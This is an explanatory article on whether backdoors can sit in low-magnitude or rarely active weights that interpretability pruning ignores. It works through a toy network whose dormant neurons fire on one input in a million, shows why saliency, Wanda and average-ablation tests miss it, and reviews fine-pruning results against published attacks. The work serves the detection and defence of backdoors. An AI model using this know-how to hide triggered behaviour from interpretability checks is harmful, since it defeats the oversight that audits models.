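# Backdoors and rare-trigger behaviour hidden in low-magnitude or rarely active weights

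## What is the residue of a pruned network, and why would anyone ignore it?

A backdoor is behaviour that someone has built into a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, the trigger. On other inputs the network works normally. Backdoors are mainly a topic in computer security, but they also matter for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what computation a trained network carries out. Some interpretability methods train a network so that a small, readable part accounts for most of its performance. Researchers then explain that part and set aside the rest, the residue, usually because switching it off hardly changes the network's average performance. But a behaviour with a rare trigger also hardly affects that average, so the residue could contain a backdoor that this test would miss.

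### Weights, neurons and loss

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output through a great many simple arithmetic steps. The basic unit is the neuron. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function. In a ReLU neuron, short for rectified linear unit, this function turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones alone:

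output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

A ReLU neuron with two binary inputs, a weight of 1 on each, and a bias of −1.5 outputs 0.5 when both inputs are 1 and zero in the other three cases. Its weights stay the same, but they affect the rest of the network in only one of the four cases.

The language models discussed below are transformers. They alternate layers of neurons with attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. Many transformers use a smooth version of ReLU, whose output for strongly negative sums is close to zero rather than exactly zero.

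Training starts from random weights and adjusts them step by step to lower the training loss, which measures how badly the network does on its training examples. For a language model, the loss on a single prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next. The training loss is the mean of these losses over the training text, so a kind of input that makes up one example in a million counts for a millionth of the mean.

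### Regularisation, pruning and ablation

Regularisation adds a second pressure to training, towards small weights or few of them. L2 regularisation adds λ(w₁² + w₂² + …) to the loss, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. It pulls each weight towards zero in proportion to the weight's size, so the pull fades as the weight shrinks, and weights tend to end up small but not zero. L1 regularisation instead adds λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + …), which pulls as strongly on a weight of 0.001 as on a weight of 1. *Finding Skeletons on Rashomon Ridge* (Udell, Park and NickyP, 2022) describes it as taking a fixed amount off every weight until the weight hits zero. A blunter method caps the number of nonzero weights, a count called the L0 norm, without penalising their size.

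Pruning deletes parts of a network. The rule that takes the least compute deletes the parts with the smallest magnitude first, where magnitude is the size of a single weight or the norm of a group of weights, such as an image filter. Other rules use a part's effect, which has to be measured by experiment. In an ablation, the researcher switches a part off, by setting its output to zero or freezing it at its average value, and compares the loss before and after. The part's average effect is the mean change in loss over a set of inputs. Under an average-case test, a residue counts as unimportant when its average effect is small.

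A weight's magnitude can be a poor guide to its average effect. A large weight has little average effect if it multiplies the output of a neuron that is almost always zero, and thousands of small weights can together have a large average effect.

### Backdoors and how researchers score them

Suppose a road-sign classifier gets 98% of ordinary photographs right, but almost always answers "speed limit" when a small yellow square appears on the sign. The square is the trigger, and photographs without it are clean inputs. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor behaviour appears. If the classifier answers "speed limit" on 970 of 1,000 photographs of other signs that carry the square, that rate is 97%. Someone who tests the classifier only on clean inputs will measure its 98% accuracy but won't detect the backdoor.

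Strictly speaking, a backdoor is something that someone planted, but training can also happen to produce behaviour that nobody planted for an unusual kind of input. The same difficulty arises if the test set lacks that kind of input.

### Train for sparsity, prune, read, ignore

Udell and colleagues made an early attempt to reduce a network to its working parts, in a post that came out of a research sprint of a week and a half. They proposed studying a network's "skeleton", the weights and neurons whose removal would ruin performance, in place of the whole network. They took two image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, applied L1 regularisation, and deleted every weight below 0.05. Accuracy barely fell. They had also predicted that the two networks would shrink to the same skeleton, but they found no sign of this in their measurements.

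Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) present the most developed form of the proposal in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They train transformers on Python code under a cap on the number of nonzero weights. After every training step they keep the largest-magnitude entries in each weight matrix and set the others to zero. The cap starts loose and tightens gradually, over the first half of training in most runs. In the sparsest models about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

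A weight that this cut sets to zero can come back, because training still updates it and the next cut keeps it if it is by then among the largest. The cut also keeps some small weights, because the team avoids leaving any neuron with fewer than four nonzero weights. They suspect that this rule preserves some neurons that contribute nothing.

The resulting network is sparse but still has far too many connections for anyone to read in full. So Gao and colleagues prune it separately for each of 20 small, handwritten tasks. In one task, the model must close a string in a program with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. They prune nodes, which are single neurons, single attention channels, and the points where these take information from the network's shared internal state or add to it. Each node is either on or off across all prompts and all positions in the text.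 An optimiser searches for settings that keep both the task loss and the number of active nodes low. Nodes that are off are held at their average activation over the training text, a method called mean ablation.

The team looks for the smallest circuit that reaches a task loss of 0.15. The loss is −log p, so such a circuit gives the right answer a geometric mean probability of about 86%.

At any given task loss, the circuits from the sparse models are roughly 16 times smaller than those from dense models with a similar training loss. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in the first layer detects an opening quotation mark, another identifies which kind it is, and a later attention head carries that information to where the string ends. Working out a circuit like this took a researcher about a day.

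Two kinds of evidence support leaving out everything except the circuit. First, the pruned network still does the task, while a network with only the circuit switched off does it badly. Second, and more persuasively, reading a circuit led to correct predictions about the whole model. The circuit for nested lists estimates nesting depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. If that is right, a very long list should dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The unpruned model did make this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability.

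Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect anyone to train a frontier model this way. In the forum post announcing the work, leogao (2025) says the main hope is a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3.

Other ways of finding circuits also discard what seems unimportant. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes an automatic method that tests a network's connections in turn and drops each one whose effect on the task falls below a threshold. To explain a whole task, researchers usually combine such effect scores over many examples to reduce the noise from any single one, so an effect that appears in only one example is treated as noise.

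### What the circuit leaves out

Most of the residue of a task circuit is used for other tasks. Gao and colleagues' model predicts Python code of all kinds, and the weights that play no part in closing strings help with other predictions. The team claims only that these weights are unimportant for the task in question.

The residue includes connections to and from the same components that a circuit uses. The string circuit's four central components, two neurons and two attention channels, have 41 connections to the rest of the model. The circuit uses 9 of these, and the other 32 belong to the residue. For the nested-list circuit, six channels have 283 connections in total. A backdoor that made the model close a string incorrectly after a certain variable name could in principle use connections like these, and prompts without that name would never trigger it.

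Sometimes the residue contains a second route to the same answer. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports circuits for 16 prompts in the style of children's stories. With 20 neurons each, 14 of the 16 circuits reproduced at least 95% of the model's effect on the predicted word. Switching the circuit off reduced the word's probability to a fifth or less of its former value in 11 cases. For some prompts, however, much of the probability remained, which suggests that redundant pathways outside the circuit can also produce the prediction.

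In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) examined how much of a whole network can be interpreted one weight at a time, without choosing a task first. They switched off single nonzero weights in one of the OpenAI team's sparse models, had a language model write a short rule for when each weight matters, and tested the rule on fresh text. About 15% of the weights they sampled passed their strictest check, against 0.4% in a small dense model. That is real progress, and the 15% figure is a lower bound, because the rules could refer only to nearby tokens and could not express meaning. But the method was least reliable at describing the weights with the smallest average effect. Below a certain size, a weight's effect cannot be distinguished from measurement noise, so the method cannot produce a rule for it.

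Gao and colleagues acknowledge that mean ablation is an imperfect measure of faithfulness, the degree to which a circuit describes what the full network computes. A stricter standard, causal scrubbing, requires among other things that a supposedly irrelevant node can take any value it has anywhere in the training text without harming performance on the task. In early experiments this was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. The team argues that the loss of rigour is tolerable because an artificial value should damage performance far more often than improve it. That is reasonable for nodes that vary a good deal, but less so for a node that is zero on all but one input in a million. Its average is almost exactly zero, so freezing it there imitates its normal state, and a value drawn at random from the training text would nearly always be zero too.

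Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work on small models trained on simple stories and found more immediate problems. The circuits were mostly smaller in the sparse models, as expected, and they looked readable. But the same pruning method also found a circuit of about 30 nodes for a nonsense task, in which the model had to output "is" after a sentence about a boy and "when" after a sentence about a girl. In another case, the full model used an attention head to look back at a person's name. The pruned circuit skipped that step with a trick unavailable to the full model, so an explanation of the circuit would describe something the full model does not do.

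These results are evidence against the pruning step, but as Drori says, they leave open whether sparse training itself is a good idea. Drori ablated nodes to zero instead of to their mean because this gave smaller circuits, but later thought that mean ablation might have given more faithful ones. A commenter on the post suggested letting an adversary choose which of the left-out nodes to switch off, a technique from research on parameter decomposition.

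### Removing a residue and ignoring it

Removing the residue from a network also removes any backdoor that depends on it, but a residue that is only ignored in the explanation keeps running, so the backdoor still works.

The method of Gao and colleagues removes some weights and ignores others, at different stages. The magnitude cut during training removes weights. By the end, 999 in 1,000 are zero in the sparsest models, and a zero weight cannot contribute to any behaviour, triggered or not. The pruning for each task produces a diagram and a cut-down network for testing it, but the model that would answer a user still contains every nonzero weight. If some of those weights carry a response to a trigger, that response can still fire, even if the account of the string circuit is correct.

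Removing part of a network eliminates a hidden response, at least where the response depends on that part. It also removes whatever else the part did, and the damage may show up only on inputs that nobody tested. In Drori's example, the task was to complete sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first person. All the sentences used for pruning paired a boy with a girl, so a circuit could succeed on them either by using the first name or by taking the opposite gender to the second. The full model also got 81% of sentences right when both people had the same gender, so it cannot have relied on the second rule. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, but many of those produced a circuit that assigned almost no probability to the right pronoun on same-gender sentences. Anyone who deployed such a circuit in place of the model would have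 lost an ability the model had, and could not have detected this from the pruning loss.

Udell and colleagues saw a milder form of this in their image classifiers. They tested the pruned networks on handwritten digits, which were not in the training data, and compared the answers. The higher the threshold for deleting weights, the more the answers changed, although even the highest threshold reduced accuracy on the original photographs only slightly. Changed answers to handwritten digits matter little in a classifier of frogs and aeroplanes, but in a larger model the rare behaviour that changes might be a refusal to help with something dangerous.

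### Is a nearly complete explanation enough?

*Race Along Rashomon Ridge*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, discussed moving between equally good networks to find one that is easier to interpret, for instance because more of it can be pruned. A reader doubted that being easy to prune would help much, and suggested looking for sparsity, or for neurons that match categories people already use. A co-author of the post agreed that such neurons would help, but replied that a network is not interpretable if only some of it is like this and a large remainder is not. The co-author held that guaranteed alignment requires explaining 100% of the network, because even 1% left unexplained could cause disaster.

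Few people working on the problem now expect to reach 100% soon. Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, defends full understanding as the goal and argues for approaching it through steadily stricter tests, but concedes that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests devised so far. The first commenter under that essay thought the goal out of reach, arguing that answering even one question about a model with certainty would require accounting for the whole model, to show that no hidden structure overturns the answer. Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, has similar doubts and concludes that current tools make too many errors to support very confident claims, so interpretability should serve as one safeguard among several.

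Which side is right depends a lot on what the explanation is for. An explanation of how a model closes strings loses little by leaving out the weights that close brackets. But certifying that the model has no backdoor means making a claim about every part of it, and for that purpose the author's 1% seems, if anything, generous. A sparse transformer like those Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim studied has tens of thousands of nonzero weights, so 1% of them is a few hundred, and the string circuit needs only nine.

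## Can weights that do almost nothing on ordinary inputs carry a triggered response?

They can, as simple arithmetic shows. Nobody trained the network described below, so it shows only that this is possible. Experiments are needed to find where backdoors sit in trained networks.

### A neuron that fires once in a million inputs

Take a ReLU neuron that reads 20 bits, each of which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Every weight is 0.01 and the bias is −0.195, so the neuron stays at zero until its weighted inputs add up to more than 0.195:

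output = max(0, 0.01 × (number of bits that are on) − 0.195)

The weighted inputs add up to 0.19 when 19 bits are on, which gives an output of zero, and to 0.2 when all 20 are on, which gives an output of 0.005. The trigger is all 20 bits being on, which happens on average once in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 random inputs. On all other inputs the neuron is dormant, meaning its output is zero or close to zero.

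An output of 0.005 from a single neuron would be harmless, but small outputs from many neurons can grow into a large effect over several layers. Suppose the network has 1,000 copies of this neuron, and they feed a further layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons through weights that are all 0.01, with no bias. On a triggered input, each neuron in the new layer receives 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.005 = 0.05, ten times the output of each copy. Two more layers of the same kind raise this to 0.5 and then to 5. If the last layer feeds the score for one wrong answer through another 1,000 weights of 0.01, that score rises by 50.

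A classifier or language model turns these scores, called logits, into probabilities. Each extra point multiplies an answer's odds by about 2.7, so fifty extra points will override almost anything the rest of the network computes. On clean inputs, every neuron in the block outputs exactly zero, so the score does not change.

The block has about three million weights, and none is larger than 0.01. Udell and colleagues' cutoff of 0.05 would delete them all and remove the backdoor, but ignoring the weights without deleting them would leave the backdoor working.

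### Why the signs matter

The signal grows tenfold per layer because 1,000 contributions, each scaled by 0.01, all have the same sign. If each weight after the first layer instead has a random sign, so that half are 0.01 and half are −0.01, most of the contributions cancel. The size of their sum then typically grows with the square root of the width, about 32, rather than with the width itself, so each layer shrinks the signal to about 32 × 0.01 = 0.32 of its previous size. The ReLU neurons shrink it a little further by discarding the negative half. The final score moves by about 0.00002, compared with 50 before.

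These two networks score the same on every measure based only on the sizes of individual weights. This includes the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared weights in a layer, which is 10 for both. But the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a layer can stretch any incoming signal, is 10 for the aligned weights and about 0.63 for the random ones.

Training tends to produce aligned weights. Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023), in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*, point out that when gradient descent updates a layer on a single example, the change lines up exactly with the signal that example sends into the layer. They found that updates kept roughly this structure in small image classifiers with layers 300 neurons wide, even when each update averaged over a large batch of examples.

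An aligned change to a layer of width n can also have the same effect as a random matrix whose entries are √n times larger. At width 1,000, the entries would be around 0.001 for the aligned change and 0.03 for the random matrix. So training could add a response to a wide layer through changes far smaller than the random weights already there. Whether training would build and keep such a response depends on how often the trigger appears in the training data and on the regularisation.

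### What the response costs on average

Suppose the backdoor costs 10 nats on a triggered input. A nat is the unit of the loss −log p when the logarithm is the natural one, and a rise of 10 nats means that the probability of the right answer has fallen by a factor of about 22,000. The average effect of the block is the frequency of the trigger multiplied by its cost:

average effect = 10 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.0000095 nats

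Ablating the block would improve the average loss by 0.0000095, since the response only increases the loss, but no ordinary evaluation would detect a change that small in either direction. Gao and colleagues' target loss of 0.15 is about 16,000 times larger. If the response added 100 nats of loss instead of 10, the average effect would still be below 0.0001.

This calculation does not include the size of the weights. Their size matters only through its effect on the loss on a triggered input, and the random signs showed that the arrangement of the weights can affect that loss far more than their size does.

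### Small, rarely active and unimportant on average

The toy block has low-magnitude weights, rarely active neurons, and a small average effect. These properties are easy to confuse, but each can occur without the other two, as these invented cases show.

| Part of a network | Magnitude | Active on | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 weights of 0.01 read neurons that all output 1 when the right answer is "yes", and add 10 to the score for "yes" | small | half of inputs | large |
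| One neuron with weights near 1 recognises an unusual kind of input and saves 10 nats each time | large | 1 input in 100 | 0.1 nats, easy to measure |
| One neuron with weights near 1 adds 5 to the score of every possible answer | large | half of inputs | zero, since only differences between scores matter |
| The toy block | small | 1 input in 1,048,576 | 0.0000095 nats |

Trained language models contain many small weights that matter. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, deleted the smaller half of the weights in each layer of LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta. Its perplexity, the exponential of the mean loss, rose from 5.68 to 17.29. When they chose which half to delete using the strength of each weight's input signal as well as the weight's size, perplexity rose only to 7.26. Small weights can matter partly because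 a few internal signals in large language models are about 100 times stronger than the rest, so a small weight that receives one of them can have more influence than a large weight elsewhere.

*Junk DNA Hypothesis* (2023) reports experiments that pruned small weights from pre-trained language models and then trained the models further on particular tasks. On difficult tasks, the further training could not restore what the pruning had destroyed, while easy tasks suffered much less. Testing only the easy tasks would have made the small weights look redundant.

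Rarely active neurons are also common. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that many neurons in the early layers of the models it examined never activated on a large and diverse collection of text. Some of these neurons may be incapable of activating, and others may respond to patterns too rare to appear in the collection. We can't tell which from the activations alone, so the toy neuron would look the same as one that can't activate.

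How rarely a neuron is active also depends on the data. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes neurons that are rarely active outside one context, such as French text or Go code. Switching off a single French neuron in a model with 70 million parameters raised the loss on French sequences by 8% on average and barely changed it in other contexts. If one test sequence in 1,000 were French, switching off that neuron would raise the overall loss by roughly 0.008%. In a model with 6.9 billion parameters, switching off one such neuron raised the loss on French by only 0.2%, so in larger models even a test on text that activates the neuron may show little effect.

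Large weights can turn out not to matter. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) set the two largest weights to zero in each of five language models and saw no measurable change. In five other models, they zeroed between one and six weights that earlier research had singled out for causing spikes in the models' internal signals. This severely damaged the models. In OLMo-1B, zeroing two weights raised perplexity from 13 to about 48,000. The largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B, one of the unharmed models, were bigger than those in OLMo-1B. The two groups contain different models, and the team did not look for spike-causing weights in the unharmed ones, so those models may also have critical weights that ranking by size missed.

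GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, has a neuron similar to the one in the table that raises every score equally. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes this neuron, which is in the last layer and has the 15th-largest weight norm in the model but the smallest direct effect on differences between the logits. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) explains that such neurons write almost exclusively to a few directions that the final step from internal state to logits almost ignores. But the model rescales its internal state just before that step, so a large addition in an ignored direction shrinks everything else and makes the prediction less confident. A measurement of the direct effect alone would miss this.

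### The size of a weight depends on an arbitrary choice of scale

A more basic problem with magnitude is that a ReLU network's weights can be rescaled without changing its behaviour. If a neuron's incoming weights and bias are multiplied by a positive number a, its output becomes a times larger, because max(0, az) = a × max(0, z). Dividing its outgoing weights by a cancels this change exactly, so the network computes the same function on every input, triggered or not. As *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) sets out, each hidden neuron can have its own value of a, so every ReLU network belongs to an infinite family of networks with different weights and identical behaviour.

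Setting a = 100 in the toy neuron gives incoming weights of 1, a bias of −19.5, an output of 0.5 on the trigger and outgoing weights of 0.0001. A magnitude cut at 0.05 would now keep the incoming weights and delete the outgoing ones. Setting a = 1/4 gives incoming weights of 0.0025, a bias of about −0.049 and outgoing weights of 0.04. All of these fall below the cut, including the bias, which was the only large number in the original version. The smooth variants of ReLU used in many transformers do not have this exact symmetry.

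In *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations*, Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024) randomly rescaled the neurons of a trained image classifier, which left its behaviour unchanged, and then pruned it by magnitude. The pruning removed different weights than it would have without the rescaling, and accuracy after retraining was much lower.

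*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* examined the neurons with the largest norms in the hope that they would be the important ones, but most were fairly uninteresting. The majority simply responded to the token that marks the beginning of a text. One could argue that large weights should matter because training does not pick their scale at random. L2 regularisation penalises large weights, so a weight should stay large only if this reduces the loss enough to offset the penalty.

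Gonon and colleagues propose path-magnitude, a score that rescaling does not change. A weight's score is the sum, over every route through the network that runs from an input or a bias to the output and includes that weight, of the product of the absolute values of the weights along the route. The same arithmetic gives an upper limit on how much deleting a set of weights can change the output, and the limit holds for every input, however rare. For the toy block, the limit is 3,950, which is far above the true maximum of 50 but does not suggest that the block is negligible.

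However, a high path-magnitude does not prove that a response exists. The calculation ignores signs, so the version of the block with random signs also gets 3,950, although its output barely moves. The method also does not cover attention, so it cannot yet handle a whole transformer. On the image classifier, pruning by path-magnitude gave the same accuracy as ordinary magnitude pruning when 10% to 80% of the weights were removed.

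A score that doesn't depend on scale can still be very low for a neuron that is rarely active. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) shows that rescaling neurons can put them in any order when they are ranked by the variance of their outputs. It corrects for this by multiplying the variance of a neuron's output by the sum of its squared outgoing weights. For one copy of the toy neuron, the corrected score is about 0.000000000002 at every scale. A neuron with the same outgoing weights and the same output when active, but active on half of all inputs, would score about 260,000 times higher, because the variance is averaged over inputs and the toy neuron's output hardly ever changes.

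### Normalisation layers

Most modern networks also contain normalisation layers, which rescale signals to a standard size. This is a second reason why a weight's magnitude doesn't determine its effect. In batch normalisation, the network takes a neuron's weighted sum, subtracts its mean over a batch of training examples and divides by its standard deviation. It then multiplies the result by one learned number and adds another. Doubling all the neuron's incoming weights also doubles the mean and the standard deviation, so the output stays the same.

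The toy neuron works equally well in this form. Its weighted sum has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of about 0.022, so the trigger puts it 4.47 standard deviations above the mean, while 19 bits put it 4.02 above. With a threshold at 4.25, the neuron outputs about 0.22 on the trigger and zero otherwise. These outputs are the same whether its weights are 0.01 or 1.

van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, draws the consequence for regularisation. In a layer with batch normalisation, an L2 penalty makes the weights smaller but does not make the function any simpler. It mainly changes how fast the layer learns, because the same update changes a small weight proportionally more than a large one. Layer normalisation, the kind common in transformers, standardises across all the neurons in a layer for one input at a time. There the function stays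 the same only if the whole weight matrix grows or shrinks together, so the relative sizes of weights within a layer still mean something.

### What importance scores give for the toy neuron

Researchers who prune networks have known for decades that magnitude is a crude guide. Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, set out to replace it with saliency, the increase in training error that follows from deleting a weight. Deleting every weight in turn to measure this would take too long, so they estimated it from the curvature of the error:

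saliency = h × u² / 2

Here u is the weight and h is the second derivative of the error with respect to it, which measures how sharply the error curves upwards as the weight changes. The formula assumes that training has converged, that the error is close to quadratic, and that the effects of deleting several weights add up. In a handwritten-digit network with 2,578 parameters, deleting weights in order of saliency raised the error much less than deleting them in order of magnitude. The formula's predictions stayed accurate for about the first 800 deletions.

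The second derivative h is an average over the training set. If the error is the squared error in the block's final output, the second derivative for one incoming weight of one toy neuron is 200 on a triggered input. On every other input it is zero, because the neuron is off and a slight change to the weight leaves it off. The average is 200 / 1,048,576, or about 0.00019, and the saliency is about 0.00000001. If the neuron and the bit it reads were both on for half of all inputs, the same weight would score 0.005, about half a million times as much. If the training set has no triggered example, the saliency is exactly zero. The digit network had about 9,300 training examples, and a sample of that size would contain the toy trigger less than 1% of the time.

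A more careful estimate of the curvature helps pruning preserve ordinary behaviour. In *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, Hassibi and Stork dropped the assumption that the effects of separate deletions add up. They trained a network with nine weights to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Pruning by magnitude and pruning by the saliency formula each deleted a weight the network needed, and retraining could not repair the damage. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, deleted a weight the network could do without and adjusted the others to keep the error at zero.

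But the curvature matrix is still an average over training examples. It contains only zeros for a weight whose neuron never fires in the training data, so the method needs a small constant, at most 0.0001, to make the calculation possible. The score then reduces to half that constant times the squared weight, which is at most 0.000000005 for the toy neuron.

Methods for large language models usually replace the training set with a small sample of text, the calibration data. The method of Sun and colleagues, called Wanda, multiplies the size of each weight by the norm of the signal it reads, which is the square root of the sum of that signal's squares over all calibration tokens:

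score = |weight| × norm of the incoming signal

They used 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens each, about 262,000 tokens in total, and found that even one sequence worked nearly as well. If each token is one draw of the 20 random bits, the toy neuron's incoming weights score about 3.6 each, because their input bits are on half the time whether or not the neuron fires. Its outgoing weights score exactly zero unless the trigger appears in the sample, which has about a 22% chance of happening. One occurrence would raise the score only to 0.00005, whereas an equal weight on the output of a neuron that outputs 0.005 on half the tokens would score 0.018.

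Wanda compares only weights that feed the same neuron. If a neuron in the next layer takes input from both ordinary neurons and toy neurons, Wanda prunes the weights from the toy neurons first. The 20 incoming weights of a toy neuron have equal scores, and pruning half of them would leave ten, which can never add up to the threshold. So Wanda would probably disable this backdoor, though partly by accident.

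How a score combines its measurements matters. *Batch-wise Adaptive Pruning* (2026) takes each neuron's highest score on any sample, so a neuron critical to one sample keeps a high score even if the other samples don't use it. With a maximum, a neuron that scored high on one triggered sample in a thousand would rank as high as one that did so on all thousand. Sun and colleagues had tried a maximum over tokens in place of their norm and found it generally worked less well, which makes sense if the goal is good average performance. *Emergent Specialization* (2025), a study of neurons that affect the prediction of rare tokens, averages the absolute change in loss from ablating each neuron, so that helpful and harmful effects don't cancel out.

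None of these choices helps if the trigger is missing from the data. A sample of 25,088 tokens, the size used in *Emergent Specialization*, would include the toy trigger about 2% of the time. *How to Score Experts for One-Shot MoE Expert Pruning* (2026) scores a model's parallel sub-networks, called experts, and deletes those with the lowest scores. It computes the scores from half a million tokens, and a sample of that size would still lack the toy trigger more than half the time.

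Calibration data can also be misleading about abilities much more common than any backdoor. *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (2026) compared several choices of calibration text for a method that deleted 60% of a model's weights. Average accuracy on two common-sense benchmarks varied by less than three points, but the model scored 52.2 on mathematics when the calibration text was mathematical and 14.5 when it was ordinary web text. A balanced mixture gave better results than web text at every level of pruning. This remedy doesn't cover an unknown trigger, because the person doing the pruning has to know which abilities to include in the mixture.

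## Where do backdoors sit in networks trained to have them?

Early measurements suggested that backdoors sit in dormant neurons. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, followed up an earlier finding that road-sign images containing a trigger activated neurons that stayed dormant on clean images. They saw the same pattern in networks for recognising faces and speech, and found that deleting the dormant neurons mostly removed the backdoor. But they also showed that a backdoor can work without dormant neurons, and later experiments with many more backdoors gave much less clear-cut results.

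### Three backdoors in dormant neurons

Liu and colleagues reproduced three backdoors that other researchers had designed. A face-recognition network identified anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as one chosen person. A network for spoken digits reported a digit as the next one up when the recording contained a certain noise. A road-sign detector misread signs that had a sticky note on them. On clean inputs, the three networks were right about 98%, 99% and 85% of the time.

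The team ran clean inputs through each network, recorded the average activation of every neuron in the last convolutional layer, and deleted neurons one by one, starting with the least active. A "neuron" here means a whole channel, the output of one filter. A filter is a small group of weights that the network applies at every position in the image.

The deletions went through three phases:

1. At first nothing changed, because neither clean nor triggered inputs activated the quietest neurons.
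2. Next came neurons that only triggered inputs activated. The attack success rate fell sharply while accuracy on clean inputs held up.
3. Finally the deletions reached neurons that clean inputs activate, and accuracy dropped.

The team stopped when clean accuracy had fallen by about 4%. By then, the attack success rate had dropped from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for road signs. The road-sign attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong answer, which makes the backdoor harder to eliminate.

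The backdoor neurons were quiet, but they weren't the quietest in the layer. The attack success rate collapsed only after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons were removed. Deleting only the quietest half would have left all three backdoors working.

### Backdoors that share neurons with ordinary behaviour

Liu and colleagues then trained new versions of the three networks in which clean and triggered inputs activated the same neurons. This shared activity was confined to 3% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer in the road-sign network, and to 15% in the speech network.

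Pruning now destroyed the ordinary behaviour before it removed the backdoor. By the time the face backdoor began to fail, accuracy on clean faces was below 23%. Pruning the speech network until its backdoor's success rate fell to 13% reduced clean accuracy by 55% instead of 4%. In the road-sign network, accuracy fell while the backdoor kept working.

Two mechanisms could explain how the same neuron can serve both clean inputs and the backdoor. A ReLU neuron's output has no upper limit, so a moderate output can signal an ordinary feature and a very large one can signal the trigger. A trigger can also work by suppressing neurons that clean inputs activate. In both cases, ablating the neuron would damage performance on clean inputs, so it would score as important on an average-case test. Such a backdoor would be in the part of the network that researchers keep and try to explain, not in the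 residue.

Fine-tuning, meaning a short period of further training on clean data, can also help locate a backdoor. Gradient descent changes a neuron's weights only if some training input activates the neuron. Fine-tuning should therefore leave a backdoor neuron unchanged if clean inputs never activate it, but overwrite it if the network also uses it on clean inputs. Liu and colleagues tried fine-tuning alone and fine-pruning, which is pruning followed by fine-tuning. The table gives the attack success rates.

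| Network | Backdoor | Untreated | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | original | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces | shared neurons | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | original | 77% | 43.5% | 2% |
| Speech | shared neurons | 78% | 52% | 0% |
| Road signs | original | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Road signs | shared neurons | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

The road-sign results fit the explanation well. Fine-tuning barely weakened the original backdoor but more than halved the success of the one with shared neurons. The speech results don't fit, since fine-tuning worked slightly less well against the backdoor with shared neurons. The face results fit even less well, because fine-tuning alone eliminated the original backdoor, although its neurons had looked dormant on clean faces. Either those neurons were not completely inactive, or the backdoor also depended on other weights that fine-tuning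 on clean faces updates.

Fine-pruning did at least as well as fine-tuning in all six cases, and it never lowered clean accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points.

### Fine-pruning on a wider range of backdoors

Fine-pruning has had mixed results since then. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu and Koffas, 2025) compared 12 attacks and 17 defences, mainly on ResNet-18, a common image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. Fine-pruning left the attack success rate above 70% for seven attacks and below 20% for the other five.

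One of those five was the only backdoor in the set that its designers wrote directly into the weights instead of training. It runs through a single neuron in each layer before the output, which makes it the most similar to the toy network. Fine-pruning cut its success rate to 0.03%.

Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, ran fine-pruning against six attacks on three datasets, again with ResNet-18. These are the attack success rates that remained:

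| Attack | Trigger | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB (road signs) | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | fixed visible patch | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Trojan | small stamped picture | 2.1% | 99.99% | 99.1% |
| Blend | faint picture over the whole image | 14.0% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| WaNet | slight warping of the image | 0.8% | 10.8% | 0.2% |
| IAB | pattern that differs for each image | 0.3% | 75.6% | 0.1% |
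| LIRA | learned pattern, invisible to people | 0.2% | 8.0% | 0.3% |

Fine-pruning can remove an attack's backdoor on one dataset and leave it intact on another. Results can also differ when the dataset and type of network are the same. Xu and Koffas also tested Blend on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, and their attack still succeeded 99.99% of the time after fine-pruning, compared with 14% here. The two teams used different trigger pictures and different shares of poisoned training images, which contain the trigger to teach the network the backdoor.

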